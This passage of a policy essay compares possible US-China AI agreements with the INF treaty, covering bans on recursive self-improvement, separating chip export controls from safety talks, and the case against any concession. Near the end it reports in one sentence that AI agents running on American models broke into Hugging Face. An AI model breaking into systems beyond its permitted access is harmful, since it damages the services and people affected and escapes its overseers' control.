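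Governments could also ban one activity for everyone, which comes closest to the global double zero. In his November essay Amodei proposes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human control. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wants to ban artificial superintelligence. Such a ban would apply equally to both countries, whichever is ahead, and inspectors would not have to decide how much of the activity each side was allowed.

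A ban on automating AI development would be much harder to define than a ban on the SS-20. Companies already use AI to help build AI, so the negotiators would have to specify how much help was too much. A ban would also stop the leader first, since it would be closest to the limit. If the United States accepted one while it was ahead, Beijing would have good evidence of restraint, provided it could tell that American companies were complying.

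### A safety agreement without a settlement on chips

Gorbachev separated the INF negotiations from SDI by dropping his demand for limits on SDI. Chip controls play much the same role in AI as SDI did in those negotiations. They are an American policy that China resents and the United States does not want to trade away, so if China signed a safety agreement while they remained, China would be the side making the concession. Amodei's plan assumes that China would sign on those terms.

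At least one Chinese expert, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, has recommended something similar. Before the dialogue began, Sun said that discussing chip exports in separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere" for talks on AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two countries were still discussing AI during trade consultations in September.

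Washington soon tested how far Beijing would separate them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced a rule against Chinese companies renting American computing power abroad. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule covers sales to data centres run by third parties. Suppliers will need a licence if a data centre would give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330, probably because it counts a newer, faster chip.

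China's foreign ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures". Xi nevertheless met Trump that week and, if Bessent's account is accurate, agreed to the pledge on military decisions. Bessent insisted that the two subjects were separate. He told an interviewer that a rule about human involvement had "nothing to do with competition".

So far, Beijing has in practice delinked AI agreements from chip controls, but only for agreements that required it to give up almost nothing. Its patience with an incident channel is weak evidence of what it would accept on training runs. Chips and training runs are much more closely connected than SDI and the SS-20 were. If China accepted a limit on computation while Washington controlled its supply of chips, the United States would in effect decide both how much computation China was allowed to do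 and how much it was able to do. Delinking is therefore likely to work for accident warnings, testing methods and perhaps military rules, but to fail for the agreements that would slow AI development most.

Washington could make even the smaller agreements easier by announcing no new controls in the weeks around a meeting. It would give up little by doing so, and Beijing would notice. The two leaders were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

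### The case for conceding nothing

Opponents of any concession point first to the lead, which is only six months, and Sacks concluded that "every month counts". Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies hold a strong position because of their computing power and mainly have to "avoid squandering our advantage". Even Amodei, who is interested in slowing down, believes that a China ahead in AI could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. If he is right, a mistaken concession might do irreparable damage, which would be worse than the continued competition that would follow a mistaken refusal.

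The INF negotiations offer this view some support. Reagan refused Gorbachev's demand to confine SDI to the laboratory, and Gorbachev dropped the demand and signed the treaty anyway. A hard-headed American could conclude that Beijing will also settle for an agreement on safety if Washington waits, and could cite the Shenzhen meeting as a small example.

The argument depends on the lead being easy to lose, which ChinaTalk's estimates put in doubt. If Chinese companies rely on following American ones, they will slow down to some extent when the Americans do. Amodei's own limit would allow a delay of about half a year, and ChinaTalk thinks the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. These are one publication's estimates, and Chinese companies might find other ways to advance once they had less to copy. But the estimates still weaken the claim that any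 American restraint would give China the lead.

Refusing to concede is also unlikely to leave things as they are. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like a "closing window". He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which suggested that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring this security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps look like aggression to the other. Nobody knows how likely such a reaction is, but the risk grows with the American lead, and supporters of maximising that lead tend to leave it out.

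The danger that worries Amodei most also does not come from China. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on American models, and a larger lead over Beijing would not have stopped them. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes further than Amodei and thinks that even Anthropic's safety practices are woefully inadequate for a company racing to build superintelligence. An American who agreed would want restraint for his own country's sake, whatever Beijing thought.

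The comparison with SDI has another weakness. Reagan could refuse to trade SDI because he had the Pershing IIs to offer instead. In AI, Beijing probably wants chips most from Washington, and the people who oppose any concession are most determined to withhold them.
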